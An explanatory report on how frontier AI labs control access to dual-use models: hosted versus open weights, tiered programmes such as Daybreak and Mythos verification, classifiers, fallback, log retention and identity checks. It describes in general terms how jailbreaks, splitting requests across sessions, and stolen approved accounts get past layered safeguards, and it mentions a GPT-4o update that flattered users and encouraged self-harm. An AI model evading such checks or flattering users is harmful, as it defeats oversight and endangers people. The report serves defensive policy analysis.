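# Access Design for Frontier AI Models: Tiers, Identity, Monitoring, Escalation and Testing After Launch

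## What a laboratory decides when it releases a model as a service

Access design is the set of choices a laboratory makes about who may use an AI model, for what, and how the laboratory will detect and stop misuse. These choices matter most for frontier models, the most capable of their time, because a system that can repair a bank's software can also help someone break into the bank. OpenAI and Anthropic, two American developers of such models, keep their strongest models on computers they control and sell access over the internet. They can still make these choices after release only because the models stay on those computers.

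### Hosted models and published weights

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that turn an input into an output. If a laboratory publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download it and run it on their own or a rented machine. A laboratory that keeps the weights private can still sell use of the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out a scale that runs from models no outsider can access to full publication of weights, data and code. Fine-tuning through the API is one step short of letting customers download the weights. The customer trains the model further on their own examples, but the weights stay with the laboratory.

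For access design, the main difference between hosting a model and publishing its weights is that the laboratory can later withdraw or replace a hosted model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After an update in April 2025, the chatbot model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that August. Users download that model more than three million times a month from the sharing site Hugging Face, and existing copies would keep working even if the file were taken down. A laboratory can also suspend all access to a hosted model. The page on which Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 later carried a notice suspending access to it and to its restricted counterpart,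 Claude Mythos 5, and then a notice that both were available again.

A laboratory also cannot enforce its safeguards on a downloaded copy. The user can switch off a filter that screens requests, and further training can remove the refusals that the laboratory trained into the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 examples undid the techniques meant to prevent the removal of refusals.

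*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) disputes that this is a good reason to restrict downloads. Researchers have run the same attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, so the weakness exists wherever a company sells fine-tuning access. That is true, and a laboratory that offers fine-tuning should count it as part of what it is releasing. But a host can inspect the training examples, refuse them or withdraw fine-tuning access, and nobody can do that with a copy someone else has downloaded.

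Hosting has drawbacks. Open weights let universities and small companies study and adapt a model they could never afford to train, and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines, whereas a hosted service requires customers to send their data to the laboratory. Hosting also stops protecting a model once its weights leak. The weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its maker opened hosted access, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Publishers of open models also catch up. The research group Epoch AI put their lag in hacking capability at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). A laboratory that restricts access to a hacking capability therefore gives defenders months of extra time, probably not years.

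### Agents and sequences of actions

A chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent acts in the world with limited human oversight. Somebody gives a model a goal and connects it to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a company's code repository. The model picks a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step, repeating this until it finishes or gets stuck. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes models that have gone from completing a few lines in a code editor to working alone for hours or even days. By September, OpenAI had broadly released GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) warns that, with the right tools and access, this model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

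An agent can cause harm through a sequence of steps that each look innocent, so a check that examines one request at a time has little evidence to work with. System administrators routinely list the machines on a network, check which version of a program each one runs, and try default passwords, but so do attackers. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) cites an espionage campaign, disrupted by Anthropic, in which the attackers split each intrusion into many plausible requests and continued the work across sessions.

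An agent can also do damage when its user is honest, by deleting the wrong files or probing a system it isn't authorised to touch. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) advises customers to run security agents in a sandbox (an enclosed environment cut off from sensitive live systems and the open internet), specify which systems and actions are in scope, and review the agent's riskier actions before they take effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that sandboxing is limited because some jobs require the agent to act on the outside world.

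### The same request from an owner and an intruder

OpenAI illustrates the difficulty with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A developer at a small payments firm might send it with the firm's login program, and an intruder who copied that program from a poorly secured server might send the same words. A competent model would give both the same answer, for example that the program never checks the length of a password, so an overly long one overwrites memory. The developer could use that answer to fix the flaw, and the intruder could use it to break in.

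A request or capability is dual-use if it serves both protective and harmful ends. A laboratory cannot tell these two people apart from the prompt, however carefully it reads it. Answering both would help the intruder, while refusing both would deprive defenders of a tool. OpenAI concedes that restrictions of this kind have long hindered good-faith work. To distinguish the two, the laboratory needs evidence about who holds the account, who owns the program, and what the user does before and after the request. A laboratory that wants to serve the developer has to gather some of that evidence, and different parts of a hosted service provide different pieces of it.

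### One request through the service

The developer's request first reaches the account system, which checks who is asking and what the laboratory has cleared them to do. Each account has an access tier, a level of permission that determines which models the user can reach and which safeguards apply. In Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, models answer some requests on one tier that they refuse on another. Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Fable, with the full safeguards, and as Mythos, with some of them lifted.

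The service then checks, while the user waits, whether the request or answer looks like something the tier excludes. It usually does this with a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that labels a request or an answer as allowed or suspect. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training a rival on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, the service can block it or hand it to a less capable model, which is known as fallback. Anthropic passes flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user. A developer on an ordinary account and the intruder may therefore both get the weaker model's assessment of the login program.

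If the request gets through, the model's training determines whether it complies. Laboratories train models to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as help with stealing credentials. Attackers use jailbreaks to get past both this training and the classifiers, for example by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller pieces. A universal jailbreak works across a class of harmful tasks, which makes it far more useful to attackers than one that works only once. The model's behaviour can also depend on information from other parts of the service. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

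An agent repeats this part of the path every time it uses a tool, perhaps hundreds of times in an afternoon. The laboratory may have vetted the developer once, but each tool use returns new material for the model to act on and for the classifiers to screen.

How much a laboratory can learn about past use of its model depends on the data it keeps. Under zero data retention, the provider analyses prompts and answers and then discards them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes this as the arrangement most regulated buyers wanted. It protects the customer's secrets, but the provider can't compare new requests with earlier ones. Anthropic dropped the option for its most capable models, starting with Fable 5, and keeps their traffic for 30 days.

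Reviewers can use a record of past requests to check whether a new one belongs to a pattern. The developer's history might show one program, then a patch, then a test of the patch, while the intruder's might show the same question about the login programs of eleven firms. This works only if the laboratory can link sessions to one user. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* assumes a stable identifier such as an account, and suggests that providers make throwaway identities harder to get, for example through stronger identity or payment checks.

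A person or a rule must then determine how the laboratory responds to the eleven firms. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) lists the options: block the output, reroute prompts to a safer or less capable model, or escalate the case for enforcement. In enforcement, automated systems and human reviewers consider severity, legal requirements and repeat behaviour.

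These safeguards become less effective as attackers learn, so the laboratory has to keep testing them. OpenAI uses outside red teams, specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission, to try to get past all of its defences. It also checks that old jailbreaks fail on new models. When an attack succeeds, the laboratory can change the classifiers or the training, which slightly changes the service developers use.

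### Defence in depth

Security engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. It combines several imperfect safeguards so that an attack has to get past all of them. OpenAI says it takes this approach because cybersecurity touches almost every field, so neither withholding knowledge nor vetting users is enough on its own. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* begins its list of safeguards with written policies and model training, which are in place before any request arrives.

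*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states the arithmetic behind the idea. If each layer misses a certain share of attacks, *m*₁ for the first, *m*₂ for the second and so on, and if the layers fail independently, then the share that gets past all *n* of them is

*m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *mₙ*

Three layers that each miss one attack in ten would let through one in a thousand.

The three layers may not fail independently. Suppose one attack in twenty comes from the stolen account of an approved defender. All three layers miss it, because the login looks right, the account's tier exempts it from the classifiers, and a reviewer sees a security firm doing security work. Suppose also that each layer misses one attack in ten overall, and that the layers fail independently on the remaining attacks. Slightly more than one attack in twenty then gets through, about fifty times the one in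 a thousand expected from multiplying the three miss rates. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem, because each would still miss only one attack in ten.

The formula also leaves out time. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. On that view, a real-time check is useful largely because it delays attackers long enough for later review to catch them, so it is less useful to a laboratory that does no later review.

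### From staged release to verified users

Laboratories used a cruder design before this one. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of four versions because it feared people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI called a staged release, with the 124-million-parameter version published in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI looked for misuse between releases. It found people discussing misuse on public forums but no direct evidence of it, though it acknowledged that states and skilled criminals would be harder to observe. Meanwhile, students at two universities replicated the model without OpenAI's help,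 and one group published its version.

Staged release lets a laboratory control when a model comes out but very little after that, since nobody could recall a version of GPT-2 once it was released. A closer precedent for today's tiers is the research partnerships OpenAI ran alongside the staged release. It let four research organisations study the model, and offered partners a legal agreement for research use, a secure interface to the larger versions, or both.

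Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) developed the hosted alternative into a general theory. The developer lets people interact with the model at arm's length, limits how they use it, and stops them from getting around those limits by modifying or reproducing the model. Shevlane did not think GPT-2 qualified, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and anyone could alter them. He also did not think that publishing only part of a system could solve the problem. Microsoft researchers had released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but determined users could find a substitute online. OpenAI's GPT-3 came closer to what he had in mind. Users reached it through an API, and OpenAI sorted applications into those it considered generally safe, those it banned and those it judged case by case.

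Shevlane also responded to the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers. He argued that open publication lets each user use a tool but gives them no say over how others use it, much as handing out handcuffs would not spread the power to arrest. He argued that only outside rules, from governments or independent bodies, could distribute the power to decide. The reply is half convincing, because it casts doubt on publication as a remedy but leaves power concentrated until somebody writes those rules. In the programmes of 2026, the laboratories still decide whom to admit, with Anthropic consulting the US government.

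On 5 February 2026 OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot that tied the riskier security uses of its new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, to the user's identity. OpenAI had approved GPT-3 users for the whole model, whereas the pilot applied the check to one dangerous skill. By April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* described the company as focusing less on restricting what its models do and more on verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. The scheme has since become Daybreak, and in November OpenAI added *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the systems a researcher has put in scope.

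## Who gets which capabilities

Anthropic mostly keeps the model the same across access tiers and changes the safeguards, while OpenAI changes both. A laboratory can also admit users in small groups, keep a new model to itself until the safeguards are ready, or sell a model's output without letting customers prompt it. Anthropic was doing all three by the end of 2026.

### One model under two sets of safeguards

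Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic lifts different safeguards on Mythos for different users. It gave its security partners a version without the cybersecurity safeguards. It also planned a biology programme that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones, so researchers in the programme would get no more help with hacking than Fable users.

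For most other work, Fable and Mythos are nearly interchangeable. More than 95% of early Fable sessions involved no fallback, and in those sessions Fable performed about as well as Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares the November versions directly on a benchmark of scientific research by agents, where Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. A company that writes accounting software therefore loses almost nothing by using Fable. The safeguards mostly affect security staff and biologists.

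Anthropic has since moved the line between the two. Fable 5 blocked dual-use security work. Fable 5.1, which Anthropic's *Covered Models* dates to 31 August, can look for vulnerabilities but not write exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives this as part of the reason the newer cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests. The developer at the payments firm could now ask Fable to check the login program, but so could the intruder who copied it. Drawing the line at exploits makes sense if writing the exploit is the hard part, which it may not be for a flaw as simple as a missing length check.

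The 5.2 versions followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes a single underlying model, with Fable open to everyone and Mythos open to organisations that apply through a verification programme for cybersecurity or life sciences.

Under this arrangement, Anthropic doesn't have to train a second model, but it must rely heavily on the classifiers, because anyone who reliably gets past them on Fable has the abilities that Anthropic reserves for Mythos users.

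### Models trained for security work

OpenAI has released separate models for vetted security workers. The first, GPT-5.4-Cyber, came out in April 2026, after some partners found that earlier GPT models refused dual-use questions they needed answered, Axios reported. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, GPT-5.6 Cyber in August and GPT-6 Cyber in November.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to two requests at different access levels. The first asks for a proof of concept, a small program that demonstrates a flaw, for a published vulnerability in a popular toolkit for building websites. On an ordinary account, GPT-5.5 either blocked the request or offered something safer, such as a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions. For a user in Trusted Access for Cyber, the same model wrote a vulnerable test server and an exploit to run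 against it. The second request asks the model to try that exploit on a live machine at a named internet address. GPT-5.5 declined even for the vetted user, but offered to help check systems the user's organisation owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and tested it on a practice server.

OpenAI therefore changed only the safeguards for the first request, much as Anthropic does with Mythos, and changed the model for the second. But GPT-5.5-Cyber was little more capable than GPT-5.5. OpenAI had trained it mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test.

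GPT-6 Cyber, a security-tuned version of GPT-6 Astra, is much more capable than its predecessors. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) summarises OpenAI's results. The model reproduced 1,724 known flaws in Linux, the operating system on most servers, and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a given flaw, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1%. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber's cybersecurity capability as Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

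The amount of skill that tuning adds matters because it affects how much an attacker can gain by jailbreaking the general model. The attacker gets roughly the same help as the tuned model would give if tuning only makes a model more willing, but still lacks any skill that tuning adds. OpenAI's comparisons do not show how much of GPT-6 Cyber's skill comes from tuning, because OpenAI compared it with models from an older generation instead of GPT-6 Astra.

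### Daybreak's tiers

OpenAI divided its Daybreak security project into two tiers, Blue and Red, when it released GPT-5.6 Cyber in August, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. OpenAI recommends that most security teams start with Blue, which is for work such as analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking that a patch works. Red is for authorised attacks on a customer's own systems and for controlled research into new vulnerabilities. The status of three of the models in late November 2026 was as follows:

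| Model | Standard account, or Daybreak off | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval for this model |

A Blue user can use GPT-6.2 Astra, but the model refuses their requests as much as anyone else's. Blue approval is therefore less useful to a defender who needs the strongest general model than to one who can work with GPT-6 Sol.

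GPT-6 Astra, the version before 6.2, keeps its standard safeguards for most Blue users but relaxes them for those whose organisation also has Red approval. Two Blue analysts at different organisations can therefore get different answers to the same question.

Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red, although OpenAI has made a few exceptions. Every organisation with Red approval is eligible for GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber to a select group of these organisations and has said it will extend access to the rest.

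Even Red keeps some safeguards. In May, OpenAI listed what it would still block for vetted defenders, including stealing credentials, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems.

### Why approval leaves the safeguards on

After OpenAI approves an organisation, its workspace owner must turn Daybreak on for particular people or groups, or for particular projects if the organisation uses the API. The user must then turn it on for the request. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user does this with a switch that is off by default. In the API, the customer's software sends a field naming the tier. If either step is missing, standard safeguards apply. The field does not select a model, so a customer who wants GPT-6 Cyber must also request it by name.

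The administrator's step is necessary because OpenAI approves a whole organisation, and many people can use one organisation's account. Suppose the payments firm also runs a customer-service chatbot through its OpenAI account. If approval relaxed the safeguards for the whole account, a stranger using the chatbot would get the same help as the firm's security team. OpenAI forbids customers from using Daybreak in products that outsiders can reach, and the administrator's controls let the firm comply without opening a second account.

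The switch on each request limits the exposure further. A security engineer spends much of the day on ordinary work that needs no special permission. If an agent doing that work picks up malicious instructions from a web page, it still has its standard safeguards. But approved staff can run into refusals without knowing which setting is wrong. In such cases, OpenAI advises first checking the organisation, the model and the product.

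Anthropic also requires its larger customers to have an administrator turn on access, which they assign to a role or a separate workspace. On its Team plan, access turns on automatically for every user, so a small company cannot limit it to its security staff.

### Anthropic's verification programmes

Until 6 October, Anthropic's programme for security professionals had one level of access and covered only its Opus and Sonnet models, which rank below Mythos. The new version, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, has three tiers, all of which include recent Mythos models.

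| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

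What a user is allowed to do with Mythos therefore now depends on their access tier. Users with Defense Access can have Mythos help confirm that a reported flaw is real. Those who develop exploits as a line of work need Red Team Access, which has stricter identity and security checks. Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops working.

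Specialized Access, the third tier, is for teams that attack critical systems, such as power grids, with permission and can show what Red Team Access prevents them from doing. Running such a system does not by itself qualify a company, and Anthropic expects most companies that run one to use Defense Access. Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government.

The programme covers the cheaper models because they too have become dangerous. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. A programme that vetted only Mythos users would have left out Opus 5.5, the higher-scoring model.

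Biologists have gained access more slowly. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that Fable would continue to block professional biology and drug development, leaving most researchers in those fields with Opus. By then, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a life-sciences programme developed with the US government. By November, it had expanded the programme and was inviting biomedical research organisations to apply for Mythos. Approval for cybersecurity does not extend to biology, and the biology safeguards stay on in all three of the tiers above.

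OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them.

The difference may exist because early access protects people less in biology. A software company that finds a flaw first can send out a patch before attackers learn of it, but a laboratory that discovers how to make a virus more dangerous has no comparable way to protect everyone in advance.

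### Results without access to the model

A customer can also benefit from Mythos without sending it a prompt. Since 21 August, Anthropic has run Mythos inside Claude Security, a product that looks for vulnerabilities in a company's code. After an administrator turns the product on, a user selects a code repository for Mythos to scan and receives a list of findings, each with a category, severity rating, confidence rating and suggested fix. A person must approve every patch. Users who want to work on a fix interactively do so with the models their organisation can already use.

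Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can keep steering the model towards harm. A user who receives only a patch or an alert cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic is applying the same idea to other companies' security products, which run Mythos in the background for one defined task.

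The Cyber Verification Program has since turned this idea into rules for firms that serve customers. A security firm can apply to use Claude in a managed service, in which its own staff operate the model and review everything the customer receives. It can also apply to build a product around Claude if customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

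Output-only access does not solve the problem of the copied login program. Anthropic intends Claude Security for code the customer owns, but an intruder who uploaded stolen code would receive a list of its weaknesses, ranked by severity. A patch can also reveal a flaw, since it shows which lines needed changing. The intruder would still have to write the exploit or get it from another model. Output-only access therefore withholds the most dangerous help and relies on account checks to keep attackers from getting the rest.

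### Project Glasswing

Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, announced in early April 2026, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Axios reported about 40 organisations at the time, and Anthropic later said there were roughly 50. Members included Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and US government agencies, according to Red Hot Cyber. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for its models.

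On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the first group had included few organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many of the new members maintain code that other organisations depend on. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

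By then the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to confirming, reporting and fixing them, and said it would shift its support accordingly. This bottleneck affects how quickly such a programme should grow. If a volunteer who maintains a free software library already has more reports than they can handle, having another company search the same library may do little more than add to their workload.

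Glasswing members could move to Mythos 5 when it came out a week later. Anthropic has kept Glasswing going alongside the verification programmes, and in August described it as a route for people who protect critical infrastructure.

### Holding a model back

Anthropic can also delay a new model's release to the general public. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for AI companies to slow down enough to develop the technology safely. He said the steps Anthropic had taken on its own included a pause on the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches. He explained that Anthropic's misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" needed for more capable models (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

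*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports the pause, which is separate from Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model from November to January. The release pause lasts until the classifiers improve, while the training delay has a provisional end date. Customers keep the models they already have. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the training delay does not affect the current lineup.

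The pause follows from how Anthropic distinguishes Fable from Mythos. If a powerful model needs classifiers to be suitable for everyone, Anthropic can offer a model with weak classifiers only to vetted users or to nobody. Amodei also said Anthropic had limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Anthropic decides when its classifiers are good enough. Amodei would like this to change, and suggested that legislation could let a federal centre decide when a training pause is warranted. For now, if Anthropic pauses general release, it can still give a new model to selected defenders first, as it did in April. The pause would protect people from misuse by the public, but it would also extend the time when only organisations chosen by Anthropic have the model.

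### The dispute over who gets in first

In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that security companies, which used to compete mainly on staff, data and infrastructure, now also need access to models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI help decide who gets it. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Axios also pointed out that selective access lets the laboratories earn money from a dangerous capability while keeping it restricted.

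OpenAI raised a similar objection when it launched GPT-5.4-Cyber. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters, according to Axios. About 40 organisations had Mythos Preview at the time, while OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to Trusted Access for Cyber. But OpenAI also chose who got access, giving the new model first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It now restricts GPT-6 Cyber to some of its Red customers. One factor it weighs is an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, which a large vendor can demonstrate far more easily than a two-person consultancy.

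Anthropic defends giving a small group access first by arguing that defenders could then fix flaws before attackers found them. Opening the model to everyone at once would have removed that head start. In June the company expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without adequate safeguards. A small first group can still protect many outsiders if its members maintain widely used software, since everyone who installs their updates benefits.

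That is a good argument for starting with the makers of operating systems and browsers, but a weaker one for software that only one company uses. No member of Glasswing will repair the payments firm's login program, and the firm is not allowed to use the model to repair it itself. Mackey, a commentator, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that an outside team might have little interest in waiting for the selected researchers' final report. Anthropic's own estimate supports the complaint. It said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so Glasswing's 200 members were at most about one in a thousand of them.

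The first Glasswing partners got Mythos Preview in early April. If Anthropic's forecast was right, they had between 8 and 14 months before similar models became common. Large companies with an Enterprise plan had to wait until 21 August to scan their code with Mythos, and anyone could look for vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1 from the end of that month. Individual researchers could not apply for Mythos with relaxed safeguards until 6 October, when, by the same forecast, between two and eight months remained. The critics were right about the order of access, although the gap closed faster than one might have expected from the lobbying in spring.

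Published criteria have since helped smaller applicants. An independent researcher can now apply for Defense Access with an ordinary paid account and expect a decision in about two days. A security-testing firm can support an application for Red Team Access with a recent credit for reporting a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such a credential can apply if it has been registered for at least a year, has at least two certified testers and can show evidence of recent work. Firms can prepare for these requirements without knowing anyone at Anthropic.

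They still exclude some capable people. A freelance tester who breaks into systems with their owners' permission cannot get Red Team Access or, normally, Daybreak Red, however good their record. Organisations that meet the criteria have no guarantee of approval either, and reviews for Red Team Access were taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares the system to the checks banks run on customers, with offensive security treated as the high-risk category. Helton is unsure whether Anthropic's motive is safety or protection from lawsuits.

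Money is another barrier, and both companies have tried to lower it. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund in August for organisations that help secure open-source software. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. Credits help a small organisation only if it can get into the right tier. They also bring the laboratories new customers. Neither company grants access on payment alone, and OpenAI says a contract or purchase does not guarantee approval for Daybreak.

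Organisations outside the United States face a different problem, because the US government can override a laboratory's choices. When a government order led Anthropic to suspend its newest models in June, some early partners kept Mythos Preview. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these included Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos, both American, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access. Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations first. It had been admitting members from more countries only days before the order, so its own criteria do not explain why organisations elsewhere had to wait. A European hospital that relies on Mythos to defend its network can meet all of Anthropic's requirements and still lose the model because of a US government order.

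Outsiders cannot easily check how well Anthropic applied its criteria. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company declined to name the 150 organisations it added in June. Publishing the list could help attackers find valuable logins. But Anthropic could publish how many applicants it accepted and refused by country, size and sector. This would show whether small and foreign organisations are still waiting longer, without identifying any of them.

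## Verifying people and organisations

Before OpenAI or Anthropic gives someone a restricted capability, it has to find out who they are, and it has to keep checking after approval. A laboratory may want to establish five facts about the developer at the payments firm: who the developer is, whether the same person is signing in today, who they work for, what their nationality or location is, and whether they have permission to test the login program. Each fact needs its own evidence, because a genuine passport, for example, does not show that its holder has permission to attack a bank's server.

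| Fact | Usual check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the applicant is | Government ID, sometimes with a live selfie | A real person matches the document | What they intend, and whether someone paid them to apply |
| Whether the same person is signing in | Passkey or physical security key | The user has the registered device | Who uses the session afterwards |
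| Whom they work for | Company check, administrator's application, company login | The organisation exists and accepts the user | How well it controls its staff |
| Nationality or location | Passport, network address, billing address | Citizenship, or where a connection or card appears to be | Where the user really is, and who else uses the account |
| Permission to test a system | The user's agreement to the rules | The user has made a promise | Whether the system's owner agrees |

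### NIST's assurance levels

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), last revised in 2025, define levels of strictness for the first two kinds of check. NIST wrote them for federal agencies, so they do not bind OpenAI or Anthropic, but they are useful for comparison.

Identity proofing is a one-time check that an applicant is a particular real person. At NIST's level 1, the provider compares the applicant's details with a credible source and takes some steps to link those details to the applicant. Level 2 requires more evidence and a stricter comparison, such as matching the applicant's face to the photo on a document. The applicant can complete it remotely. Level 3 requires an on-site session with a trained agent, who also records a biometric such as a fingerprint.

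Authentication checks at each sign-in that the user is the person the provider approved. Level 1 accepts a password alone. Level 2 requires two different factors, such as a password and a code from a phone app. Level 3 also requires two factors, but one must be a cryptographic key that cannot leave its device and that a fake website cannot exploit.

An account can score well on one scale and badly on the other. If a laboratory inspects an applicant's passport in person but then lets them sign in with only a password, it has excellent evidence of who applied but little evidence of who is using the account a month later.

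### OpenAI's route for individuals

Individuals who apply for Daybreak Blue must have an eligible paid plan and complete the account security steps before OpenAI lets them start identity verification.

The main step is to turn on the setting described in *Advanced Account Security*, which OpenAI offers to anyone at high risk of attack, such as journalists and political dissidents. The user registers at least two secure sign-in methods, one of which must work across devices, and saves a set of recovery keys. OpenAI then signs the user out everywhere and stops accepting passwords and emailed or texted codes. Sessions become shorter, and OpenAI emails the user about logins.

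The sign-in methods are passkeys, which replace a password with a pair of linked cryptographic keys. When a user registers a physical security key that follows the FIDO2 standard, the device creates the pair. The private key stays on the device, and OpenAI receives the public key. At each sign-in, OpenAI sends a random number, the user touches the device, and the device signs the number with the private key. OpenAI checks the signature with the public key. The signed data also identifies the website, so a signature made for a fake OpenAI page does not work on the real one.

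A password manager can copy an ordinary passkey between a user's phone and laptop, so anyone who takes over the password manager gets the passkey. OpenAI therefore requires at least one physical key whose secret nobody can copy, sync or back up. The key's model needs current FIDO2 certification. When the user registers the key, it must also send signed information about its model (attestation) so that OpenAI can confirm that the model qualifies.

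OpenAI tightened this rule in stages. Its *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced in April that individuals using its most permissive cybersecurity models would need the setting from 1 June, but a passkey stored in software was enough. OpenAI later required a physical key, starting on 1 September according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI's current instructions gave existing members until 1 October.

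There may still be a gap, because a member's second sign-in method can be an ordinary passkey, and OpenAI lets members keep such passkeys for signing in. Unless the service requires the physical key before it turns Daybreak on, an attacker could bypass that key by attacking the password manager that stores the passkey. NIST allows copied passkeys only up to authentication level 2, so an account that accepts one reaches level 2 at most, even if its owner also has a level 3 device.

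Once the account is secure, the applicant verifies their identity through Persona, an outside company. According to Biometric Update, the process includes a government ID, a know-your-customer check (a banking practice that screens a customer's identity and background), and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. This remote check could reach NIST's identity level 2 if Persona compares the applicant with the document carefully enough, but could not reach level 3. OpenAI rejects anyone the check shows to be under 18 and reviews the other applications before granting access.

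Members can lose their approval if they turn off Advanced Account Security or no longer have a qualifying key. To get it back, they must restore the setup, verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of success. Without this rule, a thief who got into an account could replace the owner's key with a weaker sign-in method and keep the approval.

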